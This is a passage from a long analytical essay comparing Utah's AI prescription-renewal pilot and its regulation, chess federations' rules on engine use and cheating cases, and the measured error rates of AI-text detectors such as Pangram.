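| 2 | Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| 3 | Afterwards, a sample | 5–10% a month | A monthly random sample |

The state also promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice if the company keeps to the agreement. The same promise covers doctors who serve only as the named prescriber on a renewal. This is close to the opposite of the federation's principle, because by phase three most renewals could carry the name of a doctor who never saw the case and whom the state has agreed not to discipline for it.

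Patients keep the right to sue the company, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Michelle Mello of Stanford University examined the arrangement in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for errors that injure patients, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state later listed a change to the terms and conditions "to clarify liability" among its improvements to the pilot.

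### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the Medical Licensing Board, learned of the program from the news. He told the Associated Press that the state's message was "no, you don't have a say in it" (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension "pending further discussion". The board argued in its letter that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

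The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that the board's role was advisory and that medical professionals had vetted the proposal before launch. It also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed a letter written outside a public meeting. Its main argument was that a doctor still approved every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but the board's concern about refills without a doctor applies mostly to the later phases.

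The board and Doctronic also described ordinary refills differently. Doctronic's proposal said doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the board was describing what doctors should do rather than what many of them do, and a chatbot that asks eight sets of questions may be more thorough than a busy clinic.

A doctor who knows the patient may still have information that no questionnaire collects. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether the AI should have to see a patient's existing health record, and compared the information the AI has with what is usually available for renewals elsewhere. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office presented to the board, lists stronger health-record requirements and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

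### The first five months of results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises results that the state published in May. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and passed the other 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 655 of the 720 renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, on the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and agreed that the AI didn't have enough information to renew about 22 of them. Doctors thought 87 of the 280 requests that the AI passed to them could have been renewed.

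The AI therefore erred mostly on the side of caution. According to the state's slides, doctors also agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily have missed a problem it never asked about. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation.

Neither Doctronic's 91% agreement rate nor the 97% rate that includes the second reviewer would meet Legion's 98% requirement. The two companies' agreements may count disagreements differently, but the comparison makes it harder to say what result would have kept Doctronic in phase one.

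About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. This is weak evidence about how safe the AI would be on its own, because a doctor had to approve every renewal. The numbers are also small. Even if none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

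### The case for access and cost

Supporters point to the harm done when people stop taking their medicine. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that this causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion. He attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, such as running out of refills or being unable to afford the drug.

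Access to doctors is also limited. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to the company's proposal. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projected national shortage of up to 86,000 doctors by 2036 and survey data showing that new patients in large cities wait about 26 days for an appointment. A patient whose blood pressure pills run out on Friday evening may realistically have to choose between a $4 renewal and going without.

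This is a strong argument for making renewals easier, but the AI can help with only some of the obstacles, and it does nothing for someone who cannot pay for the drug. Doctronic's proposal also cites an AMA article on how doctors could save two hours a day by writing annual refills, which would address the same problem without AI. The state said on its page that it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits", because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had heard anecdotally that patients liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages.

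### The July letter and the expansion in October

Opposition spread beyond Utah in the summer. On 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, wrote to the board asking it to press for strong safeguards. On 30 July, Public Citizen and other signatories, including a teachers' and health workers' union and the National Association of Social Workers, went further in a letter asking the federation to have state boards oppose AI renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and safety.

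The 11 organisations proposed five principles. A licensed clinician who has looked at the patient's circumstances should remain answerable for every prescription. The clinician's oversight should be real, with records of when they overrode the AI. Patients should know when AI is involved. Boards should require records good enough for an investigation, and they should coordinate with federal regulators where a program may count as a medical device.

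The letter's criticism of the evidence fits Doctronic well. The company's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. Pavelle and his co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, helped write the study. Urgent care also differs a lot from managing a chronic illness over years.

The pilot keeps better records than ordinary practice in one respect. Doctronic must log every decision point in the system and report to the state monthly, whereas few clinics could later reconstruct why a doctor approved a particular refill. But the agreement also exempts the AI from the telehealth rule on giving patients their medical records, so an injured patient might struggle to get the information that the state can see.

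The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including some software, but has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

In August the pilot was still in phase one, and the state had set up a joint working group with the board. If the phase still covered only 250 patients, Doctronic had attracted only about one new patient a day. Doctronic's agreement lasted 12 months from signing, so the pilot needed an extension to continue past late October.

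Utah meanwhile approved more pilots. On 5 October, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Nolla Health's AI could write new prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month and with three stages of review by doctors. Some patients are already using it, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. By 9 October, Utah also had a pilot with August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

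In April the state had reassured the board that Doctronic's AI was "strictly prohibited" from starting new prescriptions. Less than six months later, it allowed another company, Nolla, to use AI to start prescriptions for acne. Acne is a cautious first use, and Nolla has its own agreement and safeguards. Still, Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which an AI system takes on more after its adoption, with less scrutiny than it first faced. Utah's expansion came through a new company instead, but it was quick.

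### Whether to license the AI itself

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said in the Associated Press article that "we have crossed a threshold". He thought Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something not human. He did not oppose AI prescribing, but wanted AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

The federation proposed a milder form of the idea in its 2024 report, urging boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine so that the boards could keep overseeing those who provide care, "human or otherwise". Kung asked at the time whether this meant licensing AI. Utah's office has since listed "physician licensure" for AI as one of four long-term models to evaluate. Under this model, developers would have the FDA evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing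 division would police it afterwards.

Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, while Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence. Tyroch's resolution would have the AMA write model legislation to stop the federation from enabling licences for AI "providers". States could also avoid deciding whether to license AI by copying Utah's waivers. Delaware, Kansas and Texas had enacted sandboxes for AI in health care by June 2026, and seven more states had bills pending.

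Of the two jobs a medical licence does, screening for competence carries over better to AI. The state could test a program more thoroughly than a doctor, because it can run the program on 50,000 past cases in an afternoon. A written exam would be of little use, since OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, has scored 100% on questions in the style of the national licensing exam. The residency is the more useful half of Utah's model, because it tests a system on real patients who forget their medicines and describe their symptoms badly.

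A licence also gives a doctor a personal reason to be careful, because it can be suspended. A program has no career to lose, so any deterrent would have to work on the company. Utah can already deter a company by threatening to cancel its agreement. A formal licence might add clearer standards and a fair procedure, but the state could write both into its contracts.

Whichever form the permission takes, regulators would have to decide how long it lasts. A doctor is much the same a year after passing her exams, but a company can replace its model overnight. A doctor who misremembers an interaction between two drugs also endangers only her own patients, whereas the same gap in a program could affect every patient in the state who takes both. A licence for AI would therefore have to cover a particular version, and the company would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each substantial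 update.

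## Chess federations: one bans computer help, another allows it

Chess officials have dealt with engines for about two decades, while medical regulators are only starting to deal with programs that can do part of a doctor's job. FIDE bans players from using engines during a game. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), whose members send each other moves over many months, lets them use any engine.

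### What FIDE forbids and how officials look for it

FIDE's definition of cheating covers human helpers as well as engines, so a player who takes a hint from a spectator breaks the same rule as one who looks at a phone. In practice, officials concentrate on devices. The Laws of Chess forbid players to have electronic devices in the playing venue without approval from the arbiter (the referee), and they let the arbiter have a player's clothes, bags and body inspected in private.

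FIDE's fair play regulations make it an offence to bring a phone or a forbidden gadget, such as smart glasses, into the hall, even if the player never uses it. Refusing a search is also an offence, since a player hiding a phone could otherwise decline to be searched. FIDE's *Decision Case No* (2025), an appeal ruling about another player, mentions Stefan Dox, who got a one-year ban for refusing a scan, which required no proof that he had used a computer.

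A player who suspects an opponent of cheating can complain in writing. FIDE treats the complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on an unsupported assumption that the opponent is playing too well for her rating. The Fair Play Commission investigates in confidence and can also open a case on its own initiative. Its investigators consider physical evidence, what arbiters and players saw, statistics and sometimes a grandmaster's opinion of the moves. A separate Ethics and Disciplinary Commission then decides the case. It must reach "comfortable satisfaction" that the player is guilty, a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

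### Regan's test

If nobody finds a phone, the moves may be the only evidence. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master (the title below grandmaster), developed the method FIDE has approved for analysing them.

An engine evaluates the legal moves in each position. Regan's model, which he fitted to many past games by players of known strength, then estimates how likely an honest player of a given rating is to choose each move. If there is one obvious recapture, almost everyone finds the engine's move. In a quiet position with six reasonable moves, even a strong player may often choose a different move. Adding up the probabilities of the engine's moves gives the expected number of matches with the engine in those positions, so a player does not come under suspicion just because her games were easy to play well.

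Here is a simplified version. Suppose the model expects a player to choose the engine's first choice 50% of the time. She faces 250 positions in a tournament, leaving out the opening moves that players know by heart, and chooses the engine's move in 64% of them. If each position is like a coin toss, the standard error, which measures how far chance usually moves the result, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 250) = 0.0316, or 3.16 percentage points.

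She is 14 points above expectation, so her Z-score is 14 / 3.16 = 4.43. An honest player would do that well about once in 200,000 such tournaments.

Her score is above FIDE's threshold of 4.25 for online chess but below the 5.00 it requires for in-person games. An honest player would score above 5.00 about once in 3.5 million performances. FIDE sets a higher threshold for in-person games because fewer people cheat in them. By the same reasoning as for online play, its figures imply that about one in-person performance in 3,500 involves cheating, compared with one in 100 online.

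An honest player has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of scoring 4.43 or more by luck, which is different from the probability that a player with that score is innocent. If FIDE screened a million honest performances, about five would score that high. If it also caught ten cheats, a third of the people it flagged would be innocent. The score is much stronger evidence if an arbiter had already noticed something odd about the player, because FIDE would then be testing one suspect instead of picking the most extreme result out of a million. This is a good reason to accept a lower score, 2.50, when there is other evidence.

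The real method combines three measures. The first counts matches with the engine's first choice, as in the example. The second also gives credit for moves the engine rates as equally good. The third measures how much worse the player's moves were than the best ones, which makes it harder to avoid detection by always playing the engine's second choice.

The test is weakest against players who cheat rarely. In a single game with 30 relevant positions, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so our player would have to match the engine about 96% of the time to reach a score of 5.00. A grandmaster needs far less help than that. If he played the engine's recommendation on only three of the 30 moves, his expected match rate would rise from 50% to 55%. At that rate, he would reach 5.00 only after about 2,500 positions, or more than 80 games, and the extra points could have won him several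 tournaments by then.

Even so, Regan's test has a firmer basis than AI detectors for prose. A player's past ratings give a long record of her strength, and anyone with a chess engine can check which moves it recommends.

### Online games

At home, a player can run an engine on a second computer out of view. FIDE's rules for supervised online events therefore require players to use their real names, and let organisers make them stay on camera, share their screens, and show the room and a list of running programs. These measures cannot rule out a phone behind the monitor, so statistical evidence matters more.

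A player presumed guilty because of her score can clear herself by showing that she more likely than not played fairly, but even this seems hard for most players to do. A novelist can produce drafts as evidence, as the Caine Prize winner did, but a three-minute chess game leaves no record of the player's thinking. Her best evidence would probably be a recording of the room or equally good results in a supervised hall.

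Organisers of online events may disqualify a player without proof that she cheated, but FIDE will not extend that penalty to face-to-face play without more evidence. A one-year ban for online cheating can become a six-month ban in face-to-face play. FIDE treats a commercial chess site's verdict only as an indication that it should investigate, because the site's methods are not official. In other online competitions, the site may make the final decision, and arbiters cannot intervene.

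FIDE's *Table of Changes* (2024) shows that the federation also gave itself the power to monitor private online events with prize money or top players, which brought its oversight closer to the games that cause most disputes.

### Players caught with phones

In the clearest convictions, the evidence was a device. Igors Rausis, a Latvian-born grandmaster, drew suspicion because his rating kept climbing in his fifties, when most players decline. In July 2019, at a tournament in Strasbourg, officials found a phone in a toilet he had used, and he confessed. He got a six-year ban and lost his grandmaster title. According to FIDE, the commission gave Rausis twice the three-year ban that Gaioz Nigalidze received in 2015 for using an engine on an iPod, because Rausis admitted several violations.

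Kirill Shevchenko, a top-100 player, was the next grandmaster to lose his title. His opponents complained about his behaviour from the start of the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024, and arbiters noticed that he kept going to the same toilet cubicle. On 13 October they found a phone there with a handwritten request not to touch it because a guest would need it at night. The organisers expelled him. He later wrote that he went to the toilet several times during a game and used the phone, and that he stopped leaving the board around move 30.

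His moves alone would not have been enough to convict him. For the game in question, three of eight statistical tests reached 2.50, but the Fair Play Commission conceded that it could not pick out one game and ignore the other results. It argued, correctly, that this did not clear him either, because Regan's method cannot detect much in a single game.

In March 2025 the first panel treated Shevchenko's offence as an attempt, banned him for three years, with one year suspended, and let him keep his title. His lawyers wanted the ban cut to a year at most, arguing that his method was unsophisticated and that he had not really cheated. In August 2025 the appeal panel rejected those arguments and took away his title. FIDE's rules treat attempts as cheating because people caught with a device tend to say they never used it, which is hard to disprove, and Shevchenko had confessed in any case. The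 panel also refused to treat clumsiness as a mitigating factor, since that would reward cheats for planning badly.

| Player | What the case turned on | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vermeulen, 2014 case | Engine on a phone | One-year ban |
| Nigalidze, 2015 | Engine on an iPod | Three-year ban, title revoked |
| Rausis, 2019 | Phone, confession to several violations | Six-year ban, title revoked |
| Dox, 2023 case | Refusal of a scan | One-year ban |
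| Shevchenko, 2024 | Phone, confession | Three-year ban with one year suspended, title revoked |

FIDE does not strictly need to find a device to punish a player for using computer help. In the case of a player named Tetimov, whom it banned for two years, the commission held that circumstantial evidence can be enough if it is persuasive as a whole.

### Suspicion without a phone: Hans Niemann

The best-known cheating accusation in chess did not lead to a conviction for cheating at the board. In September 2022, the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis and withdrew from the tournament the next day. He gave no reason at first, but many people took this as an accusation. Niemann then admitted cheating in online games when he was younger, but denied ever cheating in a face-to-face game.

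Carlsen later said openly that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Chess.com, the largest chess site, concluded in a 72-page report in October 2022 that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, but it had no direct proof that he had cheated in person. Regan analysed Niemann's in-person games and found nothing unusual. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled that August.

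FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 in December 2023 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation. The ruling recognised that there can be sufficient grounds for suspicion even when a full inquiry finds no cheating. This seems right, because Niemann's online record made the suspicion reasonable but could not show what he did in St Louis. As the calculation above suggests, a clean result from Regan's test could not rule out a single hint either. Someone in Niemann's position has no way to prove his innocence. FIDE's rules do not require him to, but that was little comfort to Niemann, a teenager whose opponents had already made up their minds.

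### Kramnik's accusations

For more than two years, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, accused other players of cheating. From September 2023 he posted statistics about players in Titled Tuesday, a weekly blitz (fast chess) event on Chess.com that he called "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he listed twelve top players under that label and added "Enjoy". His main targets included Hikaru Nakamura, David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky, a popular American grandmaster, commentator and streamer.

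FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026) sets out the evidence. Kramnik relied on accuracy scores, performance ratings and long runs of unusually good results. Regan and two other experts thought accuracy scores and performance ratings were unreliable as proof of misconduct. Regan found no sign of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, applied Kramnik's parameters to the 50 best blitz players on Chess.com and concluded that their streaks were normal.

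Long streaks are less surprising than they look. Suppose a grandmaster wins 90% of her online games because most of her opponents are much weaker. The chance that she wins the next 45 in a row is under 1%. But such a streak takes only about 1,100 games on average to appear, and a frequent blitz player can play that many in a few months. Searching years of her games for the best streak and then asking how likely it was is the same mistake as screening a million performances and treating the top score as proof of cheating.

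The accusations did serious harm. Navara told FIDE that he had panic attacks, slept poorly, lost 68 rating points in rapid chess and had suicidal thoughts in June 2024. Friends of Naroditsky said that he lost weight from stress and became obsessed with proving his innocence. Naroditsky, who was 29, spoke in his last stream about the strain of the allegations and was found dead the next day, according to ChessBase's *Kramnik files lawsuit against FIDE*. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death in its report as context and did not claim that Kramnik had caused it. Kramnik denies any responsibility.

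FIDE had been slow to act. ChessBase's *FIDE statement on the situation involving GM Kramnik and GM Navara* (2025) reports that in June 2025 FIDE set up a task force to evaluate Kramnik's methods, invited him to present them and asked him to drop a defamation suit against Navara. FIDE filed a disciplinary complaint only on 10 November 2025, three weeks after Naroditsky died. The three-member panel that heard the case wrote that the timing strongly suggested the complaint was a reaction to his death.

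FIDE had already rewritten its rule on false accusations in 2024. The old version described them as an abuse of freedom of expression, while the new one defines the offence as alleging cheating, in public or in private, "without acceptable grounds existing for a reasonable suspicion". Players may still report a suspicion privately to an arbiter or anti-cheating official during a competition, so that the official can watch the opponent.

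The panel found it hard to decide whether Kramnik had accused anyone. He maintained that he had published accurate statistics and asked for an investigation, and that he was not responsible for how others interpreted his posts. Two of the three panel members thought that repeatedly naming players next to suspicious-looking figures, and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions, could amount to an accusation. The chair, Khaled Arfa, disagreed. He compared the case to Carlsen's, in which a withdrawal had led to speculation, and argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation. He also thought Kramnik had reasonable grounds, since other leading players had complained publicly about cheating in Titled Tuesday.

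Arfa's argument would protect a researcher who posts a table of results without comment. It is much less convincing for a list headed "Cheating Tuesdays", because the heading is itself an accusation. As the majority pointed out, complaints about cheating in an event are also very weak evidence of whether a particular player cheated in it.

The majority's reasoning also has a weakness. The panel decided that the experts could not definitively prove Kramnik's system unreliable, because he had never fully disclosed it and they had worked from fragments. It praised his honesty in offering to cooperate with FIDE. Yet the majority relied on the experts' criticism when it found his accusations reckless. The two findings are compatible if an accuser must have good evidence before naming someone in public, because an untested method would then not be enough, even if it worked. I still expect his lawyers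 to press the point on appeal.

On 3 July 2026 the panel unanimously found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing to act as a role model. A majority also found him guilty of six other breaches, including psychological abuse and reckless accusations. The panel banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to chess. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine, but the panel held that the code does not allow both a ban and a fine for the same breach.

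Kramnik said FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns", according to World Chess. РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026) reports that he appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled the hearing for 4 December 2026, and that he has sued FIDE in a Lausanne court for about $675,000.

Kramnik's one-year ban is as long as the one Dox received for refusing a scan, and half as long as the active part of Shevchenko's. FIDE now treats a campaign of unproven accusations as an offence comparable to cheating. This may discourage people with good evidence from coming forward, but they can still report it privately. Private reporting works only if officials respond. Kramnik complained that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored him, and the panel agreed that nothing had come of his offers to FIDE.

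### Correspondence chess with engines

The ICCF runs its own world championships and awards its own grandmaster titles. Players enter their moves on a web server and typically have days to think about each one. Its rules require them to decide on their own moves but allow them to consult any publicly available source first, including engines, books, databases of old games and endgame tablebases, which list the result of every position with only a few pieces left.

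The main argument for allowing computer help is that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce. A game can last more than a year, and no arbiter can search a player's home or watch her screen for that long. Honest players would obey the ban and lose to players who ignored it.

Regan's test would not solve the problem. It relies on a record of how players of a given strength move without help, and ICCF ratings come from games in which both sides could use engines. Data from ordinary tournaments would be a poor substitute, because a player will find the engine's choice more often with four days for a move than with three minutes.

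The large chess sites Chess.com and Lichess ban engines but allow opening books in games where players have days to think about each move. Players can't earn grandmaster titles in these games, so they have less reason to cheat, and the sites can close a suspect's account on their own judgement.

A drawback of the ICCF's rule is that strong players with strong engines hardly ever lose. More than four in five games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. If 17 finalists each played all the others once and 90% of the 136 games were draws, only about 14 games would have a winner. A player who won two and drew the rest would probably finish at or near the top. Some of those wins may come from an opponent typing the wrong move or dropping out. A tournament like that needs a great many games to separate the best players from the rest.

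An ICCF title therefore means something different from a FIDE title. It shows how well a player works with engines, including which lines she has them search for days and whether she spots positions they evaluate wrongly. This skill matters less as engines improve, because a player can add something only where the engine is still wrong. FIDE has good reason to keep its ban, since spectators come to see what people can do unaided and a supervised hall makes a ban workable.

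Because the ICCF allows engines, everyone assumes its correspondence players use them. Nobody can damage a player's reputation by hinting that she uses a computer, as happened to Navara and Naroditsky.

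## How far AI use can be detected

Prizes, journals and conferences that limit AI writing, unlike the ICCF, need a way to tell whether a program wrote a text. A language model can phrase the same thought in countless ways, so a detector has no single "engine move" to look for and must judge by style. The best detectors of 2026 do this much better than their reputation suggests, but style is little evidence of how a person and a program divided the work.

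### How a trained detector classifies text

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was, because language models tend to choose likely words. People write predictable prose too, especially in formal documents or a second language, so these tools often flagged honest writers.

Pangram instead trains a neural network on examples, as *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes. Its developers collect human texts and have language models write a counterpart to each. The counterpart to a 200-word complaint about a hotel is also a short complaint about a hotel, so the network has to learn differences in style rather than topic or length. The developers then run the network on many more human texts, generate counterparts to those it wrongly flags as AI-written, and train it again.

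Pangram scores a long document segment by segment and then combines the results, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Pangram's neural network contains no list of rules that a writer accused of using AI could inspect or dispute.

Users of a detector must also choose the score above which a text is flagged. A higher threshold protects more human writers but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide what share of human writers it is willing to flag wrongly, say one in 200, and then set each detector's threshold to stay below that cap.

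### What a score of 100% means

AI detectors' percentages measure different things. GPTZero's "100% AI" expresses the model's confidence that AI wrote the whole document. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) describes its percentage as the share of the document that contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing. A 30% score on a ten-page story means Pangram classified about three pages that way, so a writer who drafted every sentence herself and then had a chatbot smooth them all could also score very high.

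Neither percentage is the probability that the writer broke a rule. According to the detector's own documentation, quoted in *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), the score is not even the probability that the label is correct. The score also doesn't establish how much of a text AI wrote. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that these percentages are a detector's outputs and that nobody has independently confirmed the proportions. To work out the probability of guilt from a score, a jury needs to know the detector's error rates on similar writing, the base rate, and whether its own rule forbids AI editing.

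### Error rates on human and AI prose

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. The passages came from novels, news, blogs, résumés and reviews, and four language models wrote a counterpart to each. At the middle threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.1% but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. The free detector, an old classifier called RoBERTa, flagged 95% of the human passages.

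Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three AI detectors on 495 passages by 99 established authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. All three caught nearly everything that newer models wrote from a simple request. When the models had samples of an author's work to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations overall. Pangram missed a quarter of the imitated scientific writing but only one of 99 imitated pieces of fiction, which is encouraging for literary prizes.

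*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English and caught 97% of the fully AI-generated ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but its competitors also did well in the test. Given a plain request and a single text, Google's chatbot model Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one human text. The researchers remark that *Granta*, which asked Claude about a Commonwealth winner in May, was not naive but "just a few months early", though by that account chatbots were not yet reliable enough when *Granta* asked.

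In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) checked Pangram under more realistic conditions by scanning applications to an American master's programme, including three years of essays written before ChatGPT could have been used. Pangram flagged at least one essay from about 0.3% of those early applicants. Each applicant submitted five essays, so the false positive rate per essay was roughly 0.06%. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a rate of 0.004% for academic essays. The essay genres and detector versions may differ, but organisers should expect more errors on their own entries than a company finds in its tests.

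| Test | Human texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram | AI texts missed by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages from before 2020 | None | 1.3–2.7% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages from before 2022 | None | None from simple requests, 10% of imitations |
| Isley and colleagues | Applicants' essays, 2020–22 | 0.2–0.5% of applicants a year | Not measurable |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 English texts | None | 3% |

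A detector that makes no mistakes on n texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 0.03% for the 9,687 texts and 1.8% for Epoch AI's 165 passages of fiction.

Detection accuracy also depends on genre and length. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.49% of poems, compared with 0.01% of long creative prose. Short texts contain less evidence. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's false positive rate rose to 2.5% on restaurant reviews under 50 words, and *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4's ability to catch AI text depended heavily on length. The organizers of a poetry prize therefore have much less reason to trust a detector's score than the organizers of a novel prize.

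Detectors can also miss text from newer language models until the detectors are retrained. In May 2026 Pangram acknowledged that it had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Its next major version, Pangram 4, misses 0.34% of AI text in the company's own tests (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 4 Technical Report*). If someone may have used a newly released model to write a story, a clean result from an older version of a detector is weak evidence that the story is human-written.

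### Edited and mixed text

These low error rates mostly apply to texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a program. Many disputed works combine human and AI writing.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of their improved versions and 80% of the improved versions of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The researchers conclude that using detectors penalizes acceptable editing. But their instruction asked the model to rewrite, so the result is little evidence of how often Pangram would flag text in which a model only corrected the punctuation.

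Detectors usually miss light AI editing. *SnapJudge* reports tests in which no detector caught more than 13% of texts with minor AI polishing, although the best caught 65% after major polishing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) describes a classifier that labelled 32% of AI-edited texts as human. A jury that wants to catch light editing would have to flag many more people. When Isley and colleagues also counted essays that Pangram labelled "mixed", the share of early applicants with a flagged essay rose from under 1% to between 6% and 12%, and almost all of these applicants must have been innocent.

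Researchers do not agree on what "AI-edited" means. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies the label only above a certain amount of editing.

AI use may also become detectable from a text's ideas. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge who came up with a text's content separately from who worded it. In test stories where people had retold a model's ideas in their own words, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI's 98% of the time, compared with 68% for an earlier specialised detector. This could eventually help the Caine Prize enforce its ban on AI-generated text, which applies even after a complete rewrite. However, the sample was small, and a human writer can come up with a conventional idea without AI.

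Software that rewrites AI text can also defeat detectors. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram withstood one such product, while GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten text. Karr and colleagues tested newer versions of both detectors against a different product and found that each missed more than 96%. Neither result is likely to last, because the makers of detectors and of rewriting software keep responding to each other. Careful cheats are more likely to escape than careless ones, as at ICML.

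### The old finding about non-native writers

In 2023 Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that detectors were more likely to flag English writing by non-native speakers as AI-generated. The result became famous through press coverage. Fortune (2023) also reported that the author Janelle Shane ran part of her own book through two detectors, and one rated it "very likely to be AI-written."

Liang's finding about non-native writers was sound for the tools of the time, but it is a poor guide to the best current ones. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of Liang's 91 non-native essays. This alone proves little, because the essays have been public for years and a company could have trained on them. Isley and colleagues provide better evidence. They found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or applicants who had taken an English test.

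Free detectors still risk flagging human writing as AI-generated. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Corrections by human editors raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, so the detectors were partly responding to how polished the writing was. Results in English also do not carry over to other languages. One free detector flagged 81% of human-written passages in Kazakh, according to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026).

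An institution that tells an accused writer it "used an AI detector" gives them almost no information unless it names the tool and version.

### False accusations among 7,800 entries

Suppose a prize receives 7,800 stories, about as many as the Commonwealth prize did in 2026. The rates that follow are assumptions, since nobody knows the true ones. If AI wrote 5% of the stories, there are 390 AI stories and 7,410 human ones. A detector that catches 90% of AI stories and wrongly flags 1% of human stories gives

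0.90 × 390 = 351 correct flags, and 0.01 × 7,410 = 74 wrong ones.

Of the 425 writers the prize has flagged, 74 (17%) are innocent. If the detector wrongly flagged only one human story in 10,000, the expected number of innocent writers flagged would fall to 0.74, but the prize would still have about an even chance of flagging at least one.

| AI share of entries | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Innocent share of those flagged |
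|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 351 | 74 | 17% |
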